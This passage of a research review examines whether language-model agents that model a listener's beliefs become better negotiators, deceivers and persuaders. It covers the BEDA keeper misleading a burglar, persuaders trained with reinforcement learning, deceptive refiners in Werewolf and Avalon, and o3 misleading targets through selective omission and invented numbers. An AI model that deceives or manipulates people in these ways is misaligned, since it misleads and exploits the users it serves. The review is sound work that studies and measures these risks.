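*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model could often infer the other side's preferences but predicted that side's next action much less accurately. A seller who knows what a buyer wants still has to predict whether a demand will win a concession or end the talks.

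Direct tests of explicit modeling in negotiation give mixed results. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) took a buyer that already learned from examples and added a prompt to consider the seller's costs and likely moves. In one setting with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, this raised the buyer's score only slightly, from 1.760 to 1.792.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit when the goal was agreement. Six GPT-4.1 agents negotiated over a sports facility, where only 3 of 720 possible deals suited everyone. A program used Bayes' rule to estimate each party's preferences from its offers and statements. All six agreed in 37% of runs when no one had these estimates, 46% when only the lead negotiator had them, and 62% when everyone did.

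The accuracy of the estimates doesn't explain the improvement. When every agent instead used GPT-4.1 to estimate the others' preferences directly, full agreement fell to 32% of runs, although the lead negotiator's estimates were about as accurate as the program's. A version that used only offers was less accurate than either but produced full agreement in 56% of runs. Konishi and colleagues also assume that parties describe their preferences truthfully, so the seller who pretends to want late delivery could mislead their program.

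### Choosing what to say from what the listener knows

An agent may do better if a program turns its beliefs into a restriction on what it says. In BEDA, a scaffold that Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, designed, a small trained classifier reads the conversation and estimates which facts are true and which of them the listener knows. The program then passes only suitable facts to the language model, which writes the message. BEDA allows a speaker A to tell a listener B a fact E in an "adversarial" move if

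P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(B does not know E) ≥ 1 − ε

where P_A is A's estimated probability and ε is a small tolerance. In a cooperative "alignment" move, the second condition is that B probably does know E. The adversarial rule doesn't define deception, since any teacher who tells students something new would satisfy it. What makes the move deceptive is the goal in the prompt.

That goal is explicit in the Keeper-Burglar game, which Li and colleagues adapted from Hagendorff's deception scenarios. A keeper tries to talk a burglar into opening the wrong one of two containers. In one example, a watch was in a resin container. The keeper truthfully said that this container had been opened ten hours earlier and was making noises, then recommended the other one. The burglar knew the keeper might lie but took the advice. The constraint doesn't guarantee honesty, because the language model can add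 false claims of its own.

Only the keeper had the scaffold. This table shows how often it misled the burglar:

| Keeper's model | No belief estimates | Random estimates | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 41.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.8% |
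| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |

BEDA beat the same agent without belief estimates by an average of 11.4 points, with gains ranging from 5.0 to 20.6. Random estimates, which go through the same process but contain no real information about the burglar, added only 1.9 points on average. They come close to the placebo that the Suspicion-Agent and ReCon experiments lacked. Most of BEDA's gain thus seems to come from knowing what the burglar knows, so this is some of the clearest evidence that modeling a target helps a deceiver.

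This is still evidence from an easy case. The program had a complete list of possible facts, and Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400 examples of the same game, which made it right 89% of the time. The models were small or old, and the burglar had no scaffold of its own. The keeper also had nothing to trade, so it didn't have to do the planning that the car sellers failed at.

In the other two tasks, both agents used the scaffold. In Mutual Friends, two agents have to find the one friend they share by exchanging details. BEDA raised the success rate by an average of 9.3 points over five models, mostly because the rate with GPT-3.5 rose from 10.7% to 41.1%. With GPT-4, BEDA succeeded 82.5% of the time. MindDial, an earlier scaffold that puts all the estimated beliefs into the prompt, reached 76.0%, hardly more than the 75.1% with random beliefs. This suggests that selecting which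 beliefs to use matters as much as having them.

In the CaSiNo negotiation task, two campers divide supplies. Agents with BEDA scored higher per agreement than agents with the other methods Li and colleagues tried. Both campers had BEDA, so the higher scores could reflect better trades for both and don't show that either could exploit the other. The classifier was also less accurate in CaSiNo, at 74%.

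### Training a speaker not to mislead

The keeper's success rate counts only whether the burglar picks the wrong container. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure of the false beliefs themselves, called belief misalignment. It is how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent:

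M = (1/n) × [Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(start)|]

Here φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the probability the listener gives it, and n is the number of messages. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts 50% sure that it has each. The total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. After three messages from the seller, the buyer is 60% sure there is a garden and 90% sure there is a garage, so the error is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The error rose by 0.3 over three messages, so belief misalignment is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1.

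The measure detects misleading truths as well as lies. But it also counts honest mistakes, and it gives a score of zero to a seller whose silence leaves a false belief unchanged. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs, which adds another source of error. Even so, the measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79 in 60 dialogues, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the four alternatives.

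Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and rewarded it for keeping belief misalignment low. Its score, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.11 after training, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reported reduction of 77.6%. The untuned model scored 0.42, so the reduction from that starting point was about 74%. Telling a model to be truthful was less reliable. With such a prompt, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.33 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.75.

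The honest seller also earned a lower task reward, 0.40 compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model. This is a considerable drop, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as insignificant. Honesty may not be the cause, because a model they trained only to maximize task reward also got 0.40, with a belief misalignment of 0.44. Another version, trained by imitation on filtered dialogues, reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 and kept a task reward of 0.52.

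The training result reflects what the seller was rewarded for rather than how well it could model the buyer. The reward depends on an estimate of the buyer's beliefs, and reversing the reward's sign could train a better deceiver using the same estimate. The lower score therefore shows that the seller became less inclined to deceive, at least in this one task, but doesn't show whether it became less able to. Telling the trained seller to deceive the buyer would test this directly.

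## Agents trained to change what a listener believes

Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded their seller for not misleading the buyer. Other researchers rewarded a model for moving a listener toward whatever opinion the model had to defend.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a prompted model may write down a correct belief about the other party and fail to use it, as the informed car sellers did. When the score measures how much a listener's beliefs change, training makes the model more likely to use what it believes about the listener in ways that produce that change.

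Training can use a model of the listener either to give the speaker information before each turn or to help calculate the reward. In the second case, the finished agent may not explicitly model its listener, because training has already shaped how it speaks.

### A reward for changing a listener's mind

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained two language models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to argue for a given claim. The listener during training was Qwen2.5-7B, which started out opposed to the claim, and each side spoke three times. After each reply, a program asked the listener how much it agreed with the claim, Q, and with its opposite, both on a scale from 0 to 4. Language models sometimes agree with both, so Han and colleagues combined the answers into one agreement score:

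S = 0.5 + [s(Q) − s(not Q)] / 8

A listener that fully rejects the claim scores 0, and one that fully accepts it scores 1. The reward r for an argument depends on the score before and after it:

r = (S_after − S_before) / (1 − S_before) if agreement rises or stays the same

r = (S_after − S_before) / S_before if agreement falls

If an argument moves a listener's score from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is one third, because the score rose by 0.25 out of a possible 0.75. Moving a listener from 0.75 to 1 earns the maximum reward of 1, although the score rises by the same amount. Han and colleagues added small penalties for repetition and excessive length. The persuader's prompt included an instruction not to use unverified information, but the reward does not depend on whether the arguments are true.

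The model of the listener has two parts. The counterclaim predictor is the persuader itself, prompted to list reasons for the opposite view. The attitude predictor is a small separate network that reads the conversation and estimates how much the listener agrees with each of the top three reasons. The reasons and estimates then go into the persuader's prompt. In an example about the US vice presidency, the listener's estimated agreement was 7 out of 8 for the vice president's role as successor to the president, and 4 out of 8 for the value of the tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The lower score indicated to the persuader that the second belief was easier to attack.

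This is first-order modeling because the persuader gets no estimate of what the listener thinks about it. The attitude predictor was exactly right 59.6% of the time on a five-point scale, compared with 39.7% when GPT-4o was prompted for the estimates. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 21.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### What the listener model added

To isolate the effect of this information, Han and colleagues also trained both persuaders without it, keeping the reward the same. The table shows the average change in agreement, on a 100-point scale, over three collections of debate topics. Only the Qwen listener was used in training.

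| Persuader | Listener | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with listener model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.44 | 14.70 | 19.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.38 | 12.88 | 11.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4 | 21.47 | 16.21 | 21.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Average | 11.76 | 14.60 | 17.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.07 | 19.03 | 23.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.85 | 17.66 | 18.86 |
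| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 19.19 | 28.61 | 30.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Average | 12.37 | 21.76 | 24.35 |

The listener model added 2.9 points to the Qwen persuader's average score and 2.6 to the Llama persuader's. Han and colleagues report a relative gain of 26%, but these averages give 20% and 12%. They also emphasize that their small persuaders beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that had no training for this task and scored 12.54. Both persuaders also beat GPT-4o without the listener model, so that comparison mainly shows the value of training.

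Most listeners remained unconvinced. Their average starting scores were between 21 and 30 points, so even the best-trained persuader left them close to neutral.

The information about the listener was of little use without training. Adding it to the prompts of five untrained models changed their scores with the Qwen listener by between −0.3 and +1.5 points. GPT-4o gained more from a prompt to think for longer, without the information. When Han and colleagues removed the information from the trained Qwen persuader's prompt, its score fell from 19.19 to 14.47, about the same as with plain reinforcement learning. The trained persuader evidently relied on the information, although some of the fall may reflect the unfamiliar prompt.

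The benefit came from the estimated attitudes, not the list of objections. A Qwen persuader trained with only the list scored 11.86, worse than the 14.70 it scored with no listener model. A list of objections may distract a small model unless it comes with an estimate of which ones matter to the listener.

More accurate estimates hardly helped. The persuader scored 19.42 when trained with the listener's true attitudes and 19.19 when trained with estimates from a predictor that was right about 60% of the time. A rough idea of the listener may be enough, or the numbers may help for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. Giving the persuader random attitudes, like the random estimates in the BEDA experiment, would distinguish between these explanations, but Han and colleagues did not try this.

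### Learning one listener

The Qwen persuader did worse with the listener model than without it on all three collections of topics when the listener was Llama 3.1. The attitude predictor was trained only on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, so its estimates may fit that model and its relatives best. Results with two larger listeners support this explanation. The listener model raised the average change in agreement from 7.67 to 12.08 with Qwen3-Next-80B, but lowered it slightly with GPT-4o-mini, from 10.87 to 10.79.

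Phi-4 is only an apparent exception. Plain reinforcement learning had made the Qwen persuader less convincing to Phi-4 than it was before training, and adding the listener model gained it nearly 6 points, little more than it had lost. Training against one listener can teach a speaker that listener's weaknesses, which others may not share.

In one example, the same persuader argued to all three listeners that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen's agreement rose by 37.5 points, Phi-4's stayed the same, and Llama's fell by 25 points. The persuader cited unnamed case studies to Phi-4.

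To check the listeners' reported attitudes, Han and colleagues asked human experts to infer the Qwen listener's final attitude from 100 of its conversations with the trained Qwen persuader, 20 for each point on the attitude scale. The experts chose the same point as the listener 78% of the time (kappa 0.725), so the listener's reported attitude usually matched what it had said. This doesn't show that the arguments would change a person's mind, because the experts judged the listener's opinion and not their own.

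According to GPT-4o's labels, the trained persuader also used common ground, concessions and early answers to objections more often than the untrained model, and rhetorical and social appeals less often. This style sounds more like argument than manipulation, but the labels describe only the form of an argument, and a false claim can be presented as evidence or a concession.

The listener model helped more in longer conversations. After ten turns each, the Qwen persuader with the listener model had moved the Qwen listener 10.6 points further than the one trained with plain reinforcement learning, whose effect levelled off and then shrank. The persuader with the listener model also repeated itself less, so new arguments may explain part of its lead.

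### Rewarding the next player's reply

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent for hidden-role games that uses its model of the listener to calculate the reward. They treat each speech as a Stackelberg competition, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. A leader that can predict the response can choose the move with the best outcome for itself.

For each turn in the training data, a large language model writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that would harm the speaker. It also drafts a speech. A smaller model, the refiner, then produces eight rewritten versions. For each version u, a third model estimates how likely the next player would be to give each reply:

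R(u) = Σ log P(desired reply | u) − Σ log P(undesired reply | u)

The training procedure then makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose there is only one reply of each kind. After one version of a speech, the next player has a 2% chance of saying "I'll vote for Player 5 too" and a 1% chance of saying "You're too eager to blame Player 5." The reward is log(0.02) − log(0.01), or about 0.7. If another version changes the chances to 6% and 0.5%, its reward is about 2.5. Whole sentences have far smaller probabilities in practice, but the reward depends only on their ratio.

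The third model has access to the next player's secret role, which a speaker in a real game does not know. During play, the refiner rewrites each draft, and the agent doesn't list possible replies or calculate their probabilities. Whatever the refiner learned about listeners is in its weights.

Training brought the next player's replies closer to what the speaker wanted. In a sample of 500 turns, the replies' average similarity to the desired ones, measured with a text-comparison model, rose from 0.53 to 0.73, where 1 means identical in meaning. The speeches also grew longer, so the next player may have had more to echo.

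A speaker can get the reply it wants without changing what the listener believes. In one Avalon example, an evil player's draft pleaded for trust, while the refined version argued that including that player on the team was "a calculated risk" that would provide useful information whatever happened. The next speaker agreed, but that was the Assassin, who already knew the first player was evil and so could not have been deceived by the speech. The Assassin's public agreement might still have influenced the good players.

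The refiner can also help honest players conceal things. In a Werewolf example, the Seer, a villager who can secretly check one player's role each night, had found a werewolf. In the draft speech, the Seer announced this, which would have made the Seer an obvious target. In the refined speech, the Seer still accused the werewolf but cited the previous day's discussion instead of the check, then asked another villager for an opinion. That villager agreed to vote to eliminate the werewolf, which helped the Seer's side.

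### Which roles gained

In the same mixed tournaments that included ReCon, Zhang and colleagues added the refiner to ReAct. They also used One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game with one night, one vote and some roles that can change hands. The standard errors are rough estimates, made in the same way as for ReCon:

| Game and side | ReAct | ReAct with refiner | Difference | Standard error |
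|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, villagers | 17.5% | 22.6% | +5.1 | 3 |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 79.0% | 82.1% | +3.1 | 4 |
| Avalon, good | 70.5% | 73.1% | +2.6 | 4 |
| Avalon, evil | 16.0% | 30.9% | +14.9 | 5 |
| One Night, villagers | 56.1% | 61.7% | +5.6 | 4 |
| One Night, werewolf | 40.0% | 39.6% | −0.4 | 8 |

Only the gain for evil players in Avalon is clearly larger than chance would explain. The pattern was similar for stronger agents. Werewolves that already used a learned strategy won 84.2% of games with the refiner and 72.8% without it, while the villagers' win rate rose only from 24.9% to 29.1%.

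Zhang and colleagues may have swapped the villager and werewolf columns in their results for One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Four of the five players are on the village side, so with the columns as labeled, ReAct's overall win rate should be about 53%. They report 43.1%, which a swap would explain. The 5.6-point gain would then be the werewolf's, but it would still be well within the range of chance.

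Team size can explain much of why deceivers seem to gain more than honest players in these tournaments. Replacing one evil player in Avalon changes half the team, while replacing one villager in Werewolf changes a fifth. In separate matches, Zhang and colleagues gave the refiner to a whole team, which played against a team using plain ReAct. The evil team's win rate in Avalon rose from 16% to 50%, and the villagers' win rate in Werewolf rose from 18% to 52%. Each setting had only 50 matches, but both gains are more than three standard errors from zero. The werewolves improved from 80% to 88%, and the good team in Avalon stayed at 72%.

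The refiner therefore helped most on the two sides that usually lost, one deceptive and one honest. It improves persuasion, which both liars and people trying to expose them need. Zhang and colleagues gave the refiner to only one team in each match, so the results don't show what happens when both teams have it.

A second draft alone does not explain the gains. When Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its own speeches without special training, villagers won 22% of games and evil players in Avalon won 20%, both only 4 points higher than without revision. The gains also depend on what the refiner learns. A refiner trained only to make undesired replies less likely performed almost the same as plain ReAct, while one trained only to encourage desired replies achieved most of the full gain. This may be because there are countless undesired replies, and discouraging three of them leaves the rest.

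The refiner also seemed to reduce suspicion among human players. In the 80 Werewolf games with a human player, humans cast an average of 1.08 votes per game against a refined ReAct agent and 1.58 against a plain one, though these figures again combine honest and deceptive roles.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a refiner for buyers who haggle over products. The desired reply was a price cut or an accepted bid. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 33.2% to 46.8%, and the buyer's share of the gains from trade rose from 39.8% to 56.5%. If the average deal was worth the same before and after, the buyer's total earnings doubled and the seller's stayed about the same. ReCon left the buyer with fewer deals and a smaller share of the gains than plain ReAct did.

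### Training for both sides' goals

Hwang, Yin and colleagues trained agents to state hypotheses about mental states before they speak (*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, 2025). Their method, ToMA, uses scenarios from the Sotopia simulation. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one friend wants to keep and the other wants to share.

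Starting from a partial conversation, the model writes two hypotheses about what both characters believe, want, intend, feel or know, and two possible next lines for each hypothesis. A program continues each of the four versions for up to four more turns, and another language model scores how well each character achieved its goal. The program keeps the versions with the highest average:

S = ½ (S_agent + S_partner)

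Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the versions they kept, training it to produce both the hypotheses and the lines. Because the average counts both agents' goals equally, an agent gains nothing by taking a point from its partner. This makes ToMA very different from ToMAP, whose reward counts only the persuader's success.

In the main test, both characters used the same kind of agent. Training on both hypotheses and lines (ToMA) raised goal scores more than training on lines alone, by 0.24 points on a 10-point scale for both Qwen models and 0.60 for a Llama model. The characters' relationships also improved. Longer outputs probably don't explain the difference, since the version trained only on hypotheses wrote more than ToMA but had lower goal scores.

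Unlike the ToMAP persuaders, these models benefited from a modeling step without training. Prompting GPT-5-nano to describe mental states before speaking raised its average goal score on the hardest scenarios from 6.24 to 6.67. The tasks may explain the difference. When both characters can do well, describing the other's wishes may be enough to suggest a compromise, but a persuader has to overcome the listener's objections.

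To see who benefits when only one character has the training, Hwang and colleagues also paired ToMA with untrained partners of four sizes on the hardest scenarios. They report the agent's own goal score and the average for both characters, from which one can work out the partner's score. The table compares ToMA with an untrained agent that also described mental states, and averages over the four partners:

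| Agent's size | Agent's score, prompt only | Agent's score, ToMA | Partner's score, prompt only | Partner's score, ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 3.85 | 3.77 | 6.24 | 6.59 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4.02 | 4.29 | 6.86 | 6.84 |

Training the smaller agent mainly helped its partner, while training the larger one helped the agent itself and barely changed its partner's results. Neither pattern suggests that the agents did better by pressuring their partners. Even with a partner of the same size, the ToMA agents achieved less of their own goals than the partner did. The smaller agent scored 4.01 to its partner's 5.99, and the larger one scored 4.34 to its partner's 6.48. Considering the other character's wishes seems to have made the agents accommodating.

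ToMA's successful conversations also suggest cooperation, since they relied more on compromise, accommodation and offering solutions than the untrained model's did. ToMA sometimes failed by ignoring the partner's preferences or putting itself first, though this was less common in the larger model. The largest gains came in the 13 scenarios where the characters' goals conflicted, so the training may also have made the agents better at pursuing interests opposed to their partner's.

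All of these differences are small, and language models scored the conversations. Human evaluators checked 25 conversations and accepted the main judge's reasoning about goals 84% of the time. Four different judges scored ToMA higher than the untrained model, but Gemini gave a higher score to the 7-billion-parameter version that learned only hypotheses than to full ToMA.

### Borrowing examples instead of training

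An agent can also learn from past conversations how to use a listener's beliefs, without any change to its weights. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, built a persuader that takes three steps before each turn. It classifies the listener as unwilling, hesitant or willing, infers the beliefs behind that attitude, and then chooses one of nine strategies, such as giving an example or reflecting the listener's feelings. At each step, it retrieves similar moments from 404 annotated dialogues.

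For the first step, the program combines the model's own probability for each attitude d with how often that attitude appears among the retrieved examples:

score(d) = α × P_model(d) + (1 − α) × P_examples(d)

Ma and colleagues' program picks the listener attitude with the highest score, with α set to 0.5. In one case, four of the five retrieved examples came from unwilling listeners, so the program classified the current listener as unwilling too. For choosing a strategy, Ma and colleagues gave the model's own judgment a weight of only 0.3.

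With this system, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 72.8% for attitudes, from 38.6% to 54.6% for beliefs and from 21.4% to 39.8% for strategies. GPT-5 scored 71.6%, 21.8% and 22.8% without the examples. The examples showed the smaller model how the annotators applied their labels, an advantage that has little to do with theory of mind. In the case above, the listener thanked a friend for suggesting that he study online privacy before an interview, but said he wasn't sure how relevant it was. GPT-5 reasonably called him hesitant, but the annotators had labeled him unwilling.

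Accuracy at choosing strategies is an even weaker sign of persuasive skill. It measures whether the system chose the strategy that the persuader in the dialogue used next, which may not have been the best one. The most common strategy, expressing one's own view, makes up about 30% of the labels in the full dataset, so a program that always chose it would probably have been more accurate than GPT-5.

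Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers talk to the persuader about topics of their own. Five graduate students found its responses more persuasive than GPT-5's in 42.8% of cases and less persuasive in 26.3%. When GPT-5 used chain of thought, the figures were 42.5% and 36.3%. The students judged how persuasive the responses seemed, so these percentages don't measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

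## Experiments with human participants

The persuaders trained in ToMAP sometimes failed with a language model they hadn't trained against, so their success is weak evidence of how people would respond. People may volunteer what they care about or give in just to be agreeable. Experiments with human participants can show whether a system changes people's minds, and whether it does so by inferring what a particular person thinks or by using methods that would work on almost anyone.

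### A game of selective disclosure

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames to test whether a persuader can find out what someone thinks and use it. They call this ability planning theory of mind and distinguish it from predicting what a character in a story will do. The persuader wants the target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal may raise or lower three things, such as the speed of AI development, its safety and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, of which the target knows only five.

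Suppose the target likes speed, safety and trust, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The target gives a proposal one point for each thing it raises, subtracts one for each thing it lowers, and ignores effects it doesn't know about. These invented scores follow the structure of the game:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
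| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In every game, the target is missing four facts. Two of them would persuade it to choose A, and the other two would change its mind back. The persuader can't misreport the effects, so it has to win by telling the target things that are true but misleading. The target chooses A only because it hasn't learned what is good about B. Street worried about this kind of selective omission.

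In the revealed condition, the persuader saw what the target knew and valued, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader had to ask the target for this information. The target was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score and kept its earlier choice in a tie. It answered questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteered anything.

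A persuader can also win by luck. If it discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. P peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% and used that as their threshold for success against the program.

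### Models that did not ask

In the hidden condition, 124 people won 29% of 202 games. They beat o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, by 11 percentage points (p = 0.006). The paper's figures for the model's success rate range from 10% to 20%, and the rate was not significantly above the threshold. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of its games, compared with 22% for people.

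Being told what the target thought greatly improved the model's results but didn't help people. Some participants never won and others won every time. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions, so 29% probably understates what people can do.

The model's main mistake was arguing before asking any questions. It disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and valued. None of the five language models did so in more than 23% of games. Once the model has disclosed a harmful fact, it can't take it back, so asking later may not help.

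Moore and colleagues then tried several changes to the hidden game, with 20 games for each model and version. These come close to a test of a scaffold:

- A hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences led to more questions but no clear improvement in results.
- An example of a perfectly played game raised o1-preview's success rate to 60%.
- A fixed format, in which the model had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, raised it to 80%, about as high as when the target's thoughts were revealed.

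DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the fixed format. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in every version, but did not win more often. The reasoning models could use the answers once something made them ask, but the other models apparently couldn't. The informed car sellers had a similar problem.

The gains for o1-preview are too large to be noise even with 20 games. They support the idea that an explicit modeling step can make an agent better at misleading a target. But the designers built this target so that an agent could mislead it only by modeling it.

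### People as targets

A follow-up replaced the program with people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In the first of three experiments, o3 played against the same program, and the researchers compared it with the earlier human results. In the second, human targets played the part of the program, with values assigned to them and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, human targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The success rates were:

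| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

People did clearly better than o3 against the program in the hidden condition (p < 0.001). Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as people. Its leads were significant in the revealed condition (p = 0.005 and p = 0.013) but could be due to chance in the hidden condition (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58).

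The samples with human targets are small. The second experiment has between 35 and 62 games per cell. In the third, o3's 43% comes from 23 games and its 94% from 18. The researchers had to drop many games because the target's first choice, made before any conversation, didn't fit the target's values. This removed 78% of o3's completed games in the revealed condition of the third experiment. When the researchers kept those games, o3's lead over people in that condition remained significant, but the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results did not.

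o3 hardly asked the human targets anything. In the hidden condition, the average numbers of questions about the target's mind and of facts disclosed per game were:

| Target | People's questions | o3's questions | People's disclosures | o3's disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| People with assigned values | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

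o3 disclosed about as much to every kind of target, and people forgave what the program had punished. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions when the target was a person. One explanation is that human targets volunteered information, so nobody had to ask for it.

Volunteered information can't fully explain how o3 persuaded people. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3's messages persuaded people in 51% of games but would have persuaded the program in only 2%. If o3 had used volunteered information to pick the right facts, those facts should have persuaded the program too.

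### Were the human targets deceived?

The human targets made reasonable choices. In the second experiment, they almost never chose worse than the program would have. They made the same choice in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%.

With the invented scores, for example, A and C each have one point if the persuader discloses only that A speeds up development. The program then stays with C, but a person may switch to A as a favor to the persuader. Once all the facts are counted, A is worth one point and C none, so the switch also helps the target, but B would have been better still. Targets seem to have missed their best option often, because they could earn a dollar for each best choice but collected an average of only nine cents. The success rates therefore include both cooperation and successful concealment.

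Some of o3's other tactics were plainly deceptive. In one published game against the program, o3 argued in favor of a proposal by saying it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. After learning that the target disliked both, it claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was a "10-point swing" and that the other effects were worth about three points each. The game has no such magnitudes, and the program responds only to whether something goes up or down, but a person might have believed the numbers. Moore and colleagues also describe o3 trying to change human targets' values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

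### What persuasion without questions implies

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning theory of mind. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system must model its listeners to influence them, but weaker evidence against the claim that explicit modeling makes a system more effective. The prompt variants that made o1-preview ask questions were never tested on people, so we don't know whether o3 would have been more persuasive if it had to write down what the person believed.

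The revealed condition gives some reason to expect a gain. When o3 could see the values and knowledge assigned to human targets, its messages would have persuaded the program 17% of the time, compared with 2% when it couldn't, so it evidently used some of the information. Its success rate with the people themselves rose from 51% to 66%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Counting questions is also an imperfect way to measure modeling, because a persuader can infer what someone wants from the first reply without asking. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it had trouble with long plans or with a target that gives so little feedback. They expect modeling to matter more with people who examine each argument carefully, and suggest testing this.

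### Giving a system facts about a person

Other experiments give the system information about the person instead of having it ask. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated controversial issues with a model or another person. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) cites this study as evidence that models with minimal demographic data are markedly more persuasive than humans in debates.

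A large study that Hackenburg and colleagues published the same year seems to contradict this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found only small effects of personalization. A model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information its answers contained, rather than on its size.

These findings are compatible because they concern different effects. A model's lead over human debaters reflects both its general skill at arguing and whatever it gained from the personal data. Only comparing the same model with and without the data isolates the data's effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be small. A model could therefore beat people easily in a debate even if what it knew about them contributed little to its success.

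Results differ among studies that compare personalized and generic messages. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found mixed gains from tailoring political messages to individuals, since the generic messages were already persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in how researchers define and implement personalization.

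The length of the exchange may matter too. Matz and colleagues used advertisements of 100 to 200 words, which have room for only one or two appeals, so it helps to know which appeal suits the reader. In a conversation, a model can make dozens of points, and almost anyone is likely to find some of them persuasive.

The kind of information probably matters too. A person's age and education are weak clues to their beliefs about a topic such as ocean energy. In MindGames, o3 saw the target's survey answers about the issue under discussion, and ToMAP's persuader got estimates of the listener's attitude to each counterargument. Knowing a person's beliefs about the topic could still help even if demographic data add little.

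### Do profiles predict who will change their mind?

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. In some it also had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

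The researchers then gave four language models the transcripts and the first ratings, and asked them to predict the second ratings. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief, without and with the participant's demographic data and personality scores:

| Predicting model | Transcript only | Transcript and profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
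| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

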